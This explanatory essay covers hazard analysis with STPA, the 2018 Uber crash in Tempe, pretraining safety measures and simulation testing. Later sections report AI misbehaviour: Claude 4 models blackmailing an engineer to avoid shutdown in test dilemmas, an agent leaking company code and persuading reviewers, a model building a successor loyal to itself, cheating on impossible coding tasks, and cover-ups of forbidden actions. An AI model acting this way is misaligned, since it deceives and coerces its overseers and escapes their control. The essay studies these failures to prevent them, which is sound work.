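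The fourth step is to work out why each unsafe action might occur. With the penicillin order, for example, the allergy may appear only in a scanned letter from the family doctor, which the assistant can't read. The assistant may have used the record of another patient with the same surname, or the model may have missed one line in a three-hundred-page record. Analysts can use each cause to make the requirement more specific. To address the scanned letter, they can add that an allergy check isn't complete while any document remains unread.

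Analysts also look for correct commands that are not carried out. The assistant may order the epilepsy medicine correctly, but the pharmacy has run out and reports this to an inbox that nobody opens. Other causes lie in management. If the hospital judges its wards by how quickly they process orders, doctors will learn to approve them quickly.

### How this differs from looking for broken parts

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list a system's components, work out how each could fail, and trace the effects. In the hospital, they would find that a server can crash or a network link can drop. But they could easily miss the double dose of paracetamol, where both orders are reasonable and every component works. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs produced false signals as they unfolded. This behaviour was expected, but it was missing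 from the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground. The handbook explains that analysing parts separately works only if they behave the same way alone as they do together. Similarly, Thomas (2024) notes in *STPA Introduction 2024* that dividing a system into functions doesn't help engineers notice a missing function or one that is unsafe as designed.

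It is less certain how much better STPA performs. Leveson (2003) reported that an STPA analysis was more comprehensive than a fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. But Leveson developed STPA, so an independent comparison would carry more weight.

### The order of precedence

Designers still have to choose how to meet each requirement, and the order of precedence ranks their options. They first try to remove the hazard, then limit it, then guard against it, then warn people, and only then rely on instructions. The table applies this order to the hospital.

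| Level | Measure | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The assistant drafts orders but has no power to place them | Doctors sign wrong drafts, and urgent orders wait for a signature |
| Limit | It places orders only for forty low-risk medicines, below a dose ceiling | Wrong orders within the list, mostly with milder effects |
| Guard | Separate software blocks orders that conflict with recorded allergies or other medicines | Errors in the record, and conflicts that no rule covers |
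| Warn | The doctor sees an alert about an unusual order | Alerts that a tired doctor clicks away |
| Instruct | A policy tells doctors to check the assistant's orders | Whatever a busy doctor misses |

The choice of safeguard can change how many wrong orders reach patients. Suppose, using invented figures, that the assistant writes 100,000 orders a year and 100 are seriously wrong. If it places them itself and a policy tells doctors to check them afterwards, doctors might catch 30 of the wrong orders in time, and 70 would reach patients. If separate software blocks 80, then 20 reach patients. If the assistant can only draft orders, and doctors spot 80 of the wrong drafts before signing, 20 also reach patients.

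Withholding the power to place orders is at the top of the ranking because it fully removes the danger that the assistant acts alone, but a doctor can still make a wrong order active by signing it. For chemotherapy, the hospital could also stop the assistant from drafting orders, which would leave only the errors that doctors make without it.

Combining the draft-only rule with the blocking software would cut the number to 4 if the software caught 80% of the errors that doctors missed. It would probably catch fewer, because if an allergy is missing from the record, neither the software nor a doctor checking the record can detect it.

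The averages also don't reflect the biggest advantage of withholding the power to place orders, which is that it protects patients even from failures the hospital didn't foresee. Suppose a faulty update makes the assistant produce nonsense for every patient at three in the morning. If the assistant can only draft orders, someone has to spend the morning deleting three hundred absurd drafts, but if it can place them, three hundred absurd orders are already active.

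Like the invoice agent's payment limit, permissions and dose ceilings work only if code outside the model enforces them. A dose limit written only in the hospital assistant's instructions, such as never ordering more than four grams of paracetamol a day, belongs at the bottom of the ranking with the other instructions.

Designers consider the options in the order of precedence, but the top option isn't always best. If one night doctor covers three wards, a patient in pain may wait an hour for a signature on a painkiller, which is H2. The hospital might reasonably let the assistant place orders for ordinary painkillers and only draft other orders. Whatever it chooses, the analysts have to go through the steps again, because the doctor's signature is now a command that can be missing, mistaken or late.

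### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49 (KPBS, 2019), as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

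The car's sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. But Uber's engineers had not designed the software to handle pedestrians who cross the road away from a crosswalk. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and each time it switched, it stopped using her earlier movements. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane, although she was walking steadily into the car's path.

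The software registered an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently, so its engineers had programmed a one-second delay. During the delay, the software held back the brakes while it checked the danger and looked for another path, unless the human operator took over first. It didn't alert the operator when the delay began. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually, but the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

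The car, a Volvo, also had its own emergency braking system, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the two systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit couldn't rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian moved. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

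This left the operator as the main safeguard. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one. By the night of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operator's phone was streaming a television show that night, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works.

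The case fits two of STPA's four ways that a control action can be unsafe. The software gave no braking command for a person crossing away from a crosswalk, and its emergency response came too late. Uber knew about the first hazard beforehand, because its training course prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, and operators told the investigators that they met them routinely. Yet the company left this hazard to the lowest level of the order of precedence. It had enforced a limit elsewhere by letting the cars drive themselves only on mapped routes. But it had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan, so checking for gaps of this kind was nobody's main job.

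Uber resumed road tests nine months later. The new software accounted for people crossing anywhere, kept an object's history when its classification changed, and no longer delayed braking. The engineers had moved their radars to another frequency so that Volvo's own braking system could stay on. Each car had two operators again. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

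That is an easy test, because the engineers knew exactly which crash they had to prevent. Uber also reported no rise in false alarms without the delay, but its top test speed was now 25 mph instead of 45, so the original worry remained partly untested. Still, the obstacles that had seemed to justify switching off Volvo's automatic braking took only months to overcome. The case shows that the engineers could have fixed several of the dangerous choices with technology they already had, though one crash can't prove that an earlier hazard analysis would have prevented it.

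### STPA applied to frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable AI models, have published safety frameworks describing the protective measures they will take as their models become more capable. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) notes that these frameworks mention workshops, expert discussions and forecasts, but describe no systematic method for finding hazards. To see what such a method would add, Mylius applied STPA to an AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's valuable code. For this scenario, other researchers had already sketched a safety case, which is a written argument that a system is safe enough for a given use.

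Mylius drew a control structure that included the software, the people who use and check the agent, and the teams responsible for its safeguards. The analysis listed six possible losses for the company, then focused on the loss of intellectual property and on one hazard, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius then looked for the causes of four of the resulting unsafe actions.

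Some causes were technical. For example, a command to clear the agent's memory might fail, with no check in place to catch the failure. Others concerned people and management. Staff might detect an attempted leak but delay the shutdown because an important project is running, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. Or the agent might persuade a human reviewer that suspicious work is trustworthy. Testing the model alone would reveal none of these problems, because they lie in how a company makes decisions and how its staff respond to the agent.

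Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that an unstructured analysis may miss. That seems likely, but the comparison was uneven because the earlier sketch was not meant to be exhaustive. Mylius also grants that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study covered only one hypothetical scenario and used no inside information from a developer.

On cost, Mylius points to a pilot at Google that applied STPA to the reliability of a service. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging for so little work, though judging which incidents an analysis would have prevented involves some hindsight. Mylius also argues that STPA saves money because the cost of fixing defects rises exponentially through development, but Menzies and colleagues found no such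 rise before delivery in the 171 software projects they studied.

Mylius recommends that developers state in their safety frameworks which hazard analysis method they use. Those without a structured method should try STPA on one threat, with one or two people, and compare the results with their existing list of hazards. They should record how long it takes and any serious new hazards they find. Mylius also wants trials on other threats and on a real system, with information from its developers.

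### When AI drafts the analysis

Mylius mentions that language models can do some of the steps, which is another attraction of a step-by-step method. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, warns that this help can make the finished analysis worse. The paper cites a 2024 study by Charalampidou and colleagues in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 generated. Today's models are much stronger, so that figure is probably out of date. But Siddique's argument is mainly about the effect on the human reviewer, and it would apply even if every item in the model's draft were correct.

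Engineers who start from an AI-drafted list of hazards tend to see the system in the draft's terms. Checking the listed hazards is easier than searching for missing ones, so it takes up most of their time. Engineers who do think of a missing hazard tend to wonder whether it really is one. Managers also allow less time for the whole job because the draft took only minutes. Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the hazards that engineers no longer consider because of the draft.

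Siddique puts the argument into numbers. Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards and the AI finds 65%. The four effects reduce the engineer's ability to find further hazards to 80%, 30%, 70% and 60% of its previous level, and they multiply:

0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10.

The engineer now finds only about 9% of the hazards that the AI missed, instead of 85%. Together they find 65% plus 9% of the remaining 35%, or about 68%, which is less than the engineer would have found without the draft.

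The model gives 90% if the engineer does a full analysis first and then asks the AI to find gaps, 88% if the people and the AI work separately and then merge their lists, and 84% if the AI only does formatting and similar chores.

Siddique says that none of these numbers comes from measurements of safety engineers. Some of the ranking follows directly from the assumptions. The calculation for AI-first work cuts the engineer's time by 40%, but the one for human-first work doesn't, and the 88% figure assumes three engineers instead of one. The paper also appears to contain an error. It says that starting from the AI's draft does no damage once the AI can find 74% of the hazards, but with the values above, its formula gives about 84%.

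A very good model might pass that threshold, but nobody could confirm it before release, because nobody has the complete list of hazards to compare with. As a precaution, the hospital's doctors and pharmacists can write their own list of unsafe actions before they open the model's. This takes little effort and seems worth doing even if Siddique's numbers are far off.

### Can anyone analyse a system with endless uses?

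The hospital assistant has a fairly clear job, but the language model inside it does not. *ARGOS* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for household robots. Traditional hazard analysis goes through a finite list of functions, but a robot that follows spoken or written instructions can receive an unlimited number of different ones. There are too many possible combinations of tasks, people and objects for experts to list by hand. The same objection applies to any general-purpose model. If this objection is right, the steps above work only for simple systems, which do not need them.

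Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, replies that engineers should assess each use of a model rather than the model in general. Khlaaf, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, compares this with aviation, where authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. For each use, assessors would define an operating domain that covers the application, the users, the ways into the system, the groups of people it could harm and the assets at stake. They would then look for hazards that arise from combinations of these. One example is a skin cancer classifier whose training data don't properly represent some patients, which makes it more likely to mistake a cancer on darker skin for something harmless.

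This is part of a wider argument for assessing whole systems. Khlaaf objects to treating an AI system as safe when it does what its makers intended. If a doctor asks for penicillin for an allergic patient and the assistant orders it within seconds, the assistant has done what its makers wanted but has put the patient in danger. Khlaaf also rejects FMEA for measuring the safety of AI models, because it was made for hardware that fails at random. Engineers can measure how often a pump wears out, but a software fault has a definite cause in the design.

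Khlaaf recommends building AI assessments on MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's standard for system safety, which rates each hazard by severity and likelihood. The likelihood rating is a weak point for AI because, as Khlaaf acknowledges, determining the probability of failure in these systems is an open problem. Until somebody solves it, a likelihood rating such as "remote" for a language model's error will often be an educated guess.

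STPA is another way to answer the objection, because analysts start from losses and commands instead of a list of uses. Doctors can word their requests in endless ways, and some will ask for help with tasks unrelated to medicine, such as writing a speech, but the losses stay the same. The assistant can affect patients only by placing, changing or cancelling an order, or by showing someone a text. Each of these four actions can go wrong in four ways, so the analysts have sixteen combinations to check, which they can do in an afternoon.

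The analysts can't list every context. They may think of allergies and surgery but not of a patient who is fasting for religious reasons. Permission limits help because they don't depend on the context. A dose ceiling, for example, protects patients even in situations nobody imagined, as long as the dangerous dose is above the ceiling.

Chen and colleagues try to generate the contexts automatically. Their system, ARGOS, breaks an instruction into parts, such as "child" and "hot soup", and adds properties from expert-written rules, for instance that children move unpredictably. A language model then works out how the parts could interact. In one case, a robot carrying soup makes an emergency stop for a running child, and the soup spills and scalds the child. ARGOS turned this into a requirement for gentler braking when the robot carries something hot. From 48 starting scenarios it produced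 365 hazards, which both human evaluators and another language model rated above those from simpler prompting methods. But the ratings cover only the hazards ARGOS listed, so they don't measure how many it missed.

The argument that permissions limit the problem holds best when the permissions are narrow. Even in the hospital, text is hard to control. A dose ceiling can stop an order, but it can't stop a convincing, wrong explanation from leading a doctor to order the medicine by hand. For a chatbot that only produces text, misleading users is nearly the whole risk. Its developer can still identify losses, such as a user following bad medical advice, and test for them, but the contexts vary widely from user to user.

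At the other extreme, an agent is allowed to run any program on a company's computers. It has, in effect, a single command to do anything the computer can do. Analysts then learn very little from going through the four ways, except that they should ask for narrower permissions before they continue.

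## Safety choices made in training data and early training

Developers use training to influence what a model learns and how it tends to behave. A permission limit can't change either, although it can stop the hospital assistant from ordering a medicine. Researchers can also train several nearly identical models and introduce a safety measure early in one and late in another, which would be too expensive to do with spacecraft. For language models, these experiments are the most direct test of whether early safety decisions work better than late ones.

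The developer first chooses which documents to leave out of pretraining. It may also rewrite harmful documents or add new ones that show good behaviour, and it has to decide when in pretraining to introduce them. Many developers end pretraining with midtraining, a shorter stage on carefully selected text, before moving on to post-training.

### Why later training is easier to undo

By the time post-training starts, the model has already learned from nearly all the text it will ever see. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) describe the problem as "alignment is not unlearning". Later training can teach a model to refuse requests for unsafe information, but researchers have found it difficult, and perhaps impossible, to make the model forget that information. The paper also cites evidence that safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, so a model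 that has learned to open with an apology may have changed very little otherwise.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, quote an earlier study that described such training as a thin "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. Further training on a related task quickly brings the abilities back. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards of this kind gave way within several hundred steps of further training, or fewer. (In each step, the model adjusts to one small batch of text.)

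Safeguards can weaken even when nobody means any harm. The company with the invoice agent might train its model further on ten years of its own harmless invoices. Several studies have found that ordinary training of this kind can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests.

A developer that keeps the model on its own servers can at least repeat its safety tests after each round of training. If a developer instead publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), anyone can train the model further, and the developer can't recall the copies.

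### Leaving out hazardous biology

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model trained without any text about a dangerous subject would still lack knowledge of it after further training. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) and 550 billion tokens of training data.

One model learned from unfiltered text. For the others, software searched every document for terms from a list, such as "pathogen", and flagged those containing at least two. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8.4% of the pretraining documents. The milder filter differed only in midtraining, where a small language model checked the flagged documents and removed only those it classed as hazardous. Even this two-step filter needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

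The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original test, so they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which a model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives. On the ordinary multiple-choice version they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, lowered scores slightly more. Neither method reduced general knowledge much.

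The late safeguard worked about as well as the early one until the researchers trained the models further. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of related biology text, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards withstood. When the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, but the filtered models' scores didn't change.

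This is strong evidence that late fixes can be weaker, at least for removing knowledge. But O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not a lot in absolute terms, and that other attempts might succeed where theirs failed. They also stopped training each model once it scored 50% on the original biology test, so their models are weaker than others of the same size and far weaker than frontier models.

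### What filtering can't do

A model that never learned a fact can still use it if someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that are hard for a non-expert but easy for anyone with the right scientific abstract. The models trained on filtered data answered well when given the abstract. This matters a lot for agents that can search the web, although a person who can find the abstract can also read it without the model's help.

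Circuit breaking made the models worse at using the supplied text, so it complemented filtering. Combining the two gave the best results overall, but every defence failed when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the text.

Filters also remove useful knowledge. For example, a hospital treating infections needs a model trained on text about pathogens. In midtraining, the stricter filter removed 9.4% of the documents and the two-step version removed 5.0%, so the second check would have kept almost half of what the word list flagged. Standard tests showed little damage, but O'Brien and colleagues warn that removing so much text may have effects these tests miss. They suggest that a company running a filtered model could give only trusted users access to a database of the missing knowledge.

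More precise filters may reduce the loss. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. It gave a better balance between removing dangerous abilities and keeping useful ones, resisted further training, and became more effective as models grew. The last result is encouraging because most of these experiments use small models. Even so, the paper calls filtering a "blunt instrument". Its classifier finds text related to a dangerous subject but can't pick out exactly the text that makes a model more dangerous. The paper recommends other safeguards as well.

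Another option is to keep the knowledge but isolate it. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes a pretraining method that confines knowledge with both good and harmful uses to particular modules of a model, which can be switched on or off. A hospital, for example, might get the version with the infectious disease module, while the general public gets the version without it.

### Rewriting harmful text and adding better examples

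Filtering training data appears to work less well on behaviour than on knowledge. Two earlier studies, one by Maini and colleagues, found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the difference depends on what the model has to learn. Precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, and a model can't explain a laboratory technique that was missing from its training data. But it needs no special knowledge to agree to a harmful request, and it may need training examples of harmful behaviour to recognise and refuse it. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

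Maini and colleagues kept much of the information in harmful text but changed how it was presented. They rated web documents for harm on a scale from 0 to 5, then had a language model rewrite the unsafe ones to explain the risks or historical context. In one example, a web page with a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. The rewritten text came to about 100 billion tokens.

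The team rewrote the most harmful documents as conversations in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, and as articles with a moral lesson. It also inserted a marker into harmful passages so that the model learned to predict the marker near such content. When the finished model writes an answer, software can compare several possible continuations and drop those where the marker becomes likely.

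The resulting model was small, with 1.7 billion parameters. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with, fell from 38.8% to 8.4%. Scores on standard ability tests didn't drop, though the model refused harmless requests somewhat more often.

Adding text to training data can also backfire. O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on filtered data and trained them on false information about hazardous biology, hoping it would displace the truth, but their scores on the hazardous biology test often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents still made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

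### When to start during pretraining

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), largely the same team as Maini's, then varied when the interventions began. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. One model got the rewritten text and refusals from the beginning, a second after 20% of pretraining and a third after 60%. The second and third models trained only on text rated as safe until then, and a fourth did so throughout. The researchers tested the models straight after pretraining, after identical post-training, and after an extra round of training on school maths problems.

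With ordinary text generation, the safest models straight after pretraining were those that started at 20% or 60%. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe, which fits the idea that models need some exposure to harmful content. After the extra maths training, starting at about 20% worked best.

The result changed when software used the harm marker to drop risky continuations. Starting from the beginning was then best in all three tests, perhaps because the model had more time to learn which content the marker goes with. But on prompts designed to break down the model's refusals, starting at 20% or 60% worked better even with the marker. Starting early did not obviously reduce ability, since models that started from the beginning averaged 37.2% on standard tests, compared with 36.1% for those trained only on safe text.

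Starting safety lessons as early as possible is therefore not a reliable rule for language models. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning basic language and facts first, and that safety lessons given too early may teach it only shallow habits, but they haven't tested either explanation.

The comparison also mixes timing with quantity, because a model that starts earlier sees more safety text. The researchers reply that if only quantity mattered, more safety text should have consistently produced safer models, which it didn't. That is a fair reply, but a medium amount might be better than a large amount. Separating the two effects would require giving every model the same amount of safety text at different times.

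### What models read about AI

Pretraining data include a lot of text about AI, from novels about murderous computers to research on models that deceive their makers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models pick up expectations about their own behaviour from this text. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and gave them 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model must design its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The second option is misaligned, meaning it goes against what the developers intend.

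The researchers generated millions of articles, stories and other documents in which an AI faces situations like those in the test. These documents made up about 1% of the training text. For some test questions, they generated no matching documents, to see whether the effect carried over to those questions. The table shows the share of misaligned choices before post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
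|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples was much more effective than removing bad ones, and the advantage remained after the models received identical post-training. When the researchers also told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with added good examples. Adding good examples also lowered the average score on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

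The good examples didn't have to come early. In another comparison of post-trained models, the model trained on them throughout pretraining made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time. A model trained on about a tenth as many of the documents, all in an extra billion tokens at the end, did so 15.2% of the time. A developer can therefore add good examples to a model it has already pretrained, which is much cheaper than starting again, whereas in the biology case it has to act before the model learns the facts.

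However, results are easy to influence when a test asks a model to choose between two written options. Such a test shows how the model expects an AI assistant to act, which may differ from how the model itself acts when it has real passwords and a long task. Tice and colleagues also found that their method did not prevent emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

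A test on a larger commercial-style model was less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) used a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of Tice's documents about well-behaved AIs, another on the same amount about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. They then trained all three in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

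On Tice's own questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic chats, the copies trained on good and bad examples mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the third. The copy trained on text about misbehaving AIs did better on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. When the models worked as agents, for example on impossible coding tasks that gave them an incentive to cheat, the three didn't differ significantly on average.

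OpenAI's experiment is closer to how companies train current models, so it should better predict how the documents would affect those models. But it tested only one kind of document, introduced at one stage. OpenAI says that using more documents, using different ones or introducing them earlier might work better, and that it remains interested in the approach.

### The case for acting later

A strong argument for post-training is that mistakes in pretraining can take so much computing time to correct. Each of Tice's pretraining runs took about 20,000 hours on an advanced AI chip, the Nvidia H100, for a model orders of magnitude smaller than the largest commercial ones. A developer that discovers a bad filter after pretraining may have to repeat the whole run.

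If a training data filter removes too much, the developer can teach the model the missing subject in further training, but if it removes too little, the model learns the dangerous material and later safeguards may not hold. This is a good reason to filter the most dangerous subjects more strictly than otherwise needed, as long as the developer checks what else the model loses.

Post-training takes little enough compute to allow a lot of trial and error. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents propose and test fixes for ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. Each trial took about half an hour of training on one chip. The best fixes also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced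 researchers, who had up to eight hours each. However, a fix that does well on new tests can still be undone by further training.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed case for later training. Anthropic, the researchers' employer, had found that its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats and didn't cover an AI that acts on its own. In these unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on expectations learned in pretraining, from data that included many stories about dangerous AIs.

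Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 dilemmas similar to those in a test for misaligned behaviour, with answers in which the AI behaved well. The rate of misaligned behaviour on the test fell only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this text it fell to about 1%.

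More surprisingly, training on a dataset in which the AI faces no dilemma itself produced the same improvement with only 3 million tokens, compared with 85 million for the dilemmas that resembled the test. In this dataset, a user asks for advice about a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives a careful answer in line with Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should behave. The improvement depended on the quality of the answers. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote them to fit the constitution better, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19%.

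Training on advice also produced better results in a broader audit than training on the test-like dilemmas. Training on scenarios too similar to a test can hide a problem without solving it. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like dilemmas, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in very different situations.

Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the expectations themselves. They trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, after pretraining but before teaching it to chat. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining* when they used this stage to train models on documents about a model's intended principles. Two models given identical alignment training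 afterwards could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described.

The benefits in Kutasov's study lasted through later reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding, perhaps because the later training was different. Anthropic used tasks aimed at making the model harmless, which reinforce the same behaviour as the documents. OpenAI used mathematics, coding and reasoning, which do little to reinforce what a model learned about good behaviour. The documents also differed, so it isn't clear which difference matters more. Training a model on Anthropic's documents and then giving it OpenAI's reasoning training would help to settle this.

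Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, is more pessimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The team increasingly investigates real misbehaviour. Lindsey mentions cyberattacks by Claude and other AI systems on real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. This pessimism comes from a company that already uses such training. By May 2026, Anthropic had used the methods from *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5.

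Lindsey's statement and Kutasov's results can both be right. Kutasov's first attempt generalised poorly, and the successful datasets came from trying many variants. Kutasov and colleagues also say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations their tests don't cover, and don't fully understand why their best methods work. Developers can't assume that new safety training will generalise just because an earlier dataset did. They must test it each time in situations that differ from the training text and that they have never used to choose between versions.

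## Simulation before release

Developers can test a system in unfamiliar situations by simulating the setting where it will work. Nobody gets hurt when a simulated self-driving car hits a pedestrian. Engineers can replay the same near miss after every change to the software, and a computer can run thousands of trips overnight. But engineers only learn how the car behaves in the simulation, so they need other evidence that it will behave the same way on the road.

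### What a simulation consists of

Every simulation combines a model of the environment, assumptions about which situations occur and how often, the system under test, and a measure of harm. A mistake in any of them can make a dangerous system look safe.

For the driver-assistance system, the environment model calculates how the road looks to the camera and how everything on it moves. If simulated rain darkens the road but never leaves drops on the lens, the camera will do better in the simulation than in a real storm. Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash had a similar weakness because it used ideal sensors. Other road users are also hard to imitate. In open-loop testing, engineers play the system recorded traffic that can't respond to the car, so if the car brakes for no reason, the lorry behind it doesn't react. In closed-loop testing the lorry does react, but someone has to decide how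 quickly its driver brakes.

The distribution of simulated trips can mislead even if each trip is realistic. Suppose a quarter of real trips but only 1% of simulated trips happen at night. A camera that often misses pedestrians in the dark will then barely affect the simulated failure rate.

The system under test may also differ from the one on sale. If engineers run the driving software on a fast office computer, they may not notice that the car's own computer takes 0.3 seconds longer to react. At 120 km/h, the car travels 10 metres in that time. Engineers can detect this delay by connecting the car's own computer to the simulation, a method called hardware-in-the-loop testing.

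Finally, if the carmaker measures harm only by its own car's collisions, a car that brakes hard for plastic bags gets a perfect score, even if the drivers behind it have to swerve into the next lane.

### How many trials are enough?

Even if the hospital tries its assistant on 3,000 simulated patients and finds no seriously wrong order, the assistant could still make one.

If each trial has a chance *p* of failure, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

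(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *n* × *p* ≈ 3, and

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, the test would finish with no failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the test can't show that.

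For the hospital, the bound is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. The assistant writes 100,000 orders a year, so a test with no serious errors is still compatible with 100 seriously wrong orders a year. To lower the bound to one a year, the hospital would need to test 300,000 simulated patients without a serious error. The simulated patients also have to be independent, because testing 3,000 slightly altered copies of the same ten records provides little more information than testing the ten originals.

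Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, did this calculation for self-driving cars. In 2013 the United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Treating each mile as a trial, the cars would have to drive

3 ÷ (1.09 / 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no deadlier than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

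That assumes no one dies during the test. If one person does, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the requirement rises to roughly 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer, because the test has to distinguish two very small death rates. If the cars' true rate is 20% below the human one, the fleet needs to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years, to have an 80% chance of showing the difference.

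The problem is much smaller for more frequent harms. With 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the same fleet needs only 3.9 million injury-free miles, which it can drive in two months. Road tests can therefore give a carmaker useful information about injuries, though a system that causes few injuries could still be unusually deadly in one rare situation.

A fleet of two thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under eight months, but a fleet that large would already be a sizeable commercial service, so the public would be taking part in the test. Any software update during those months would also raise doubt about whether the earlier miles still counted. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers can't "drive their way to safety" and need other methods, including simulation, though they expected some uncertainty to remain even with those methods.

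A data centre can simulate 275 million miles of driving in less than 12 years. The 3/*n* bound then applies to the simulated world, and how well it holds in the real world depends on the quality of the four parts described above.

### Making rare dangers common

Even in a simulation, most trips are uneventful, and engineers learn very little from them. Importance sampling devotes more computing time to dangerous situations without distorting the result. Engineers make dangerous events happen more often than in reality, then give each one less weight to compensate. The weight, called the likelihood ratio, is the event's real probability divided by its probability in the simulation.

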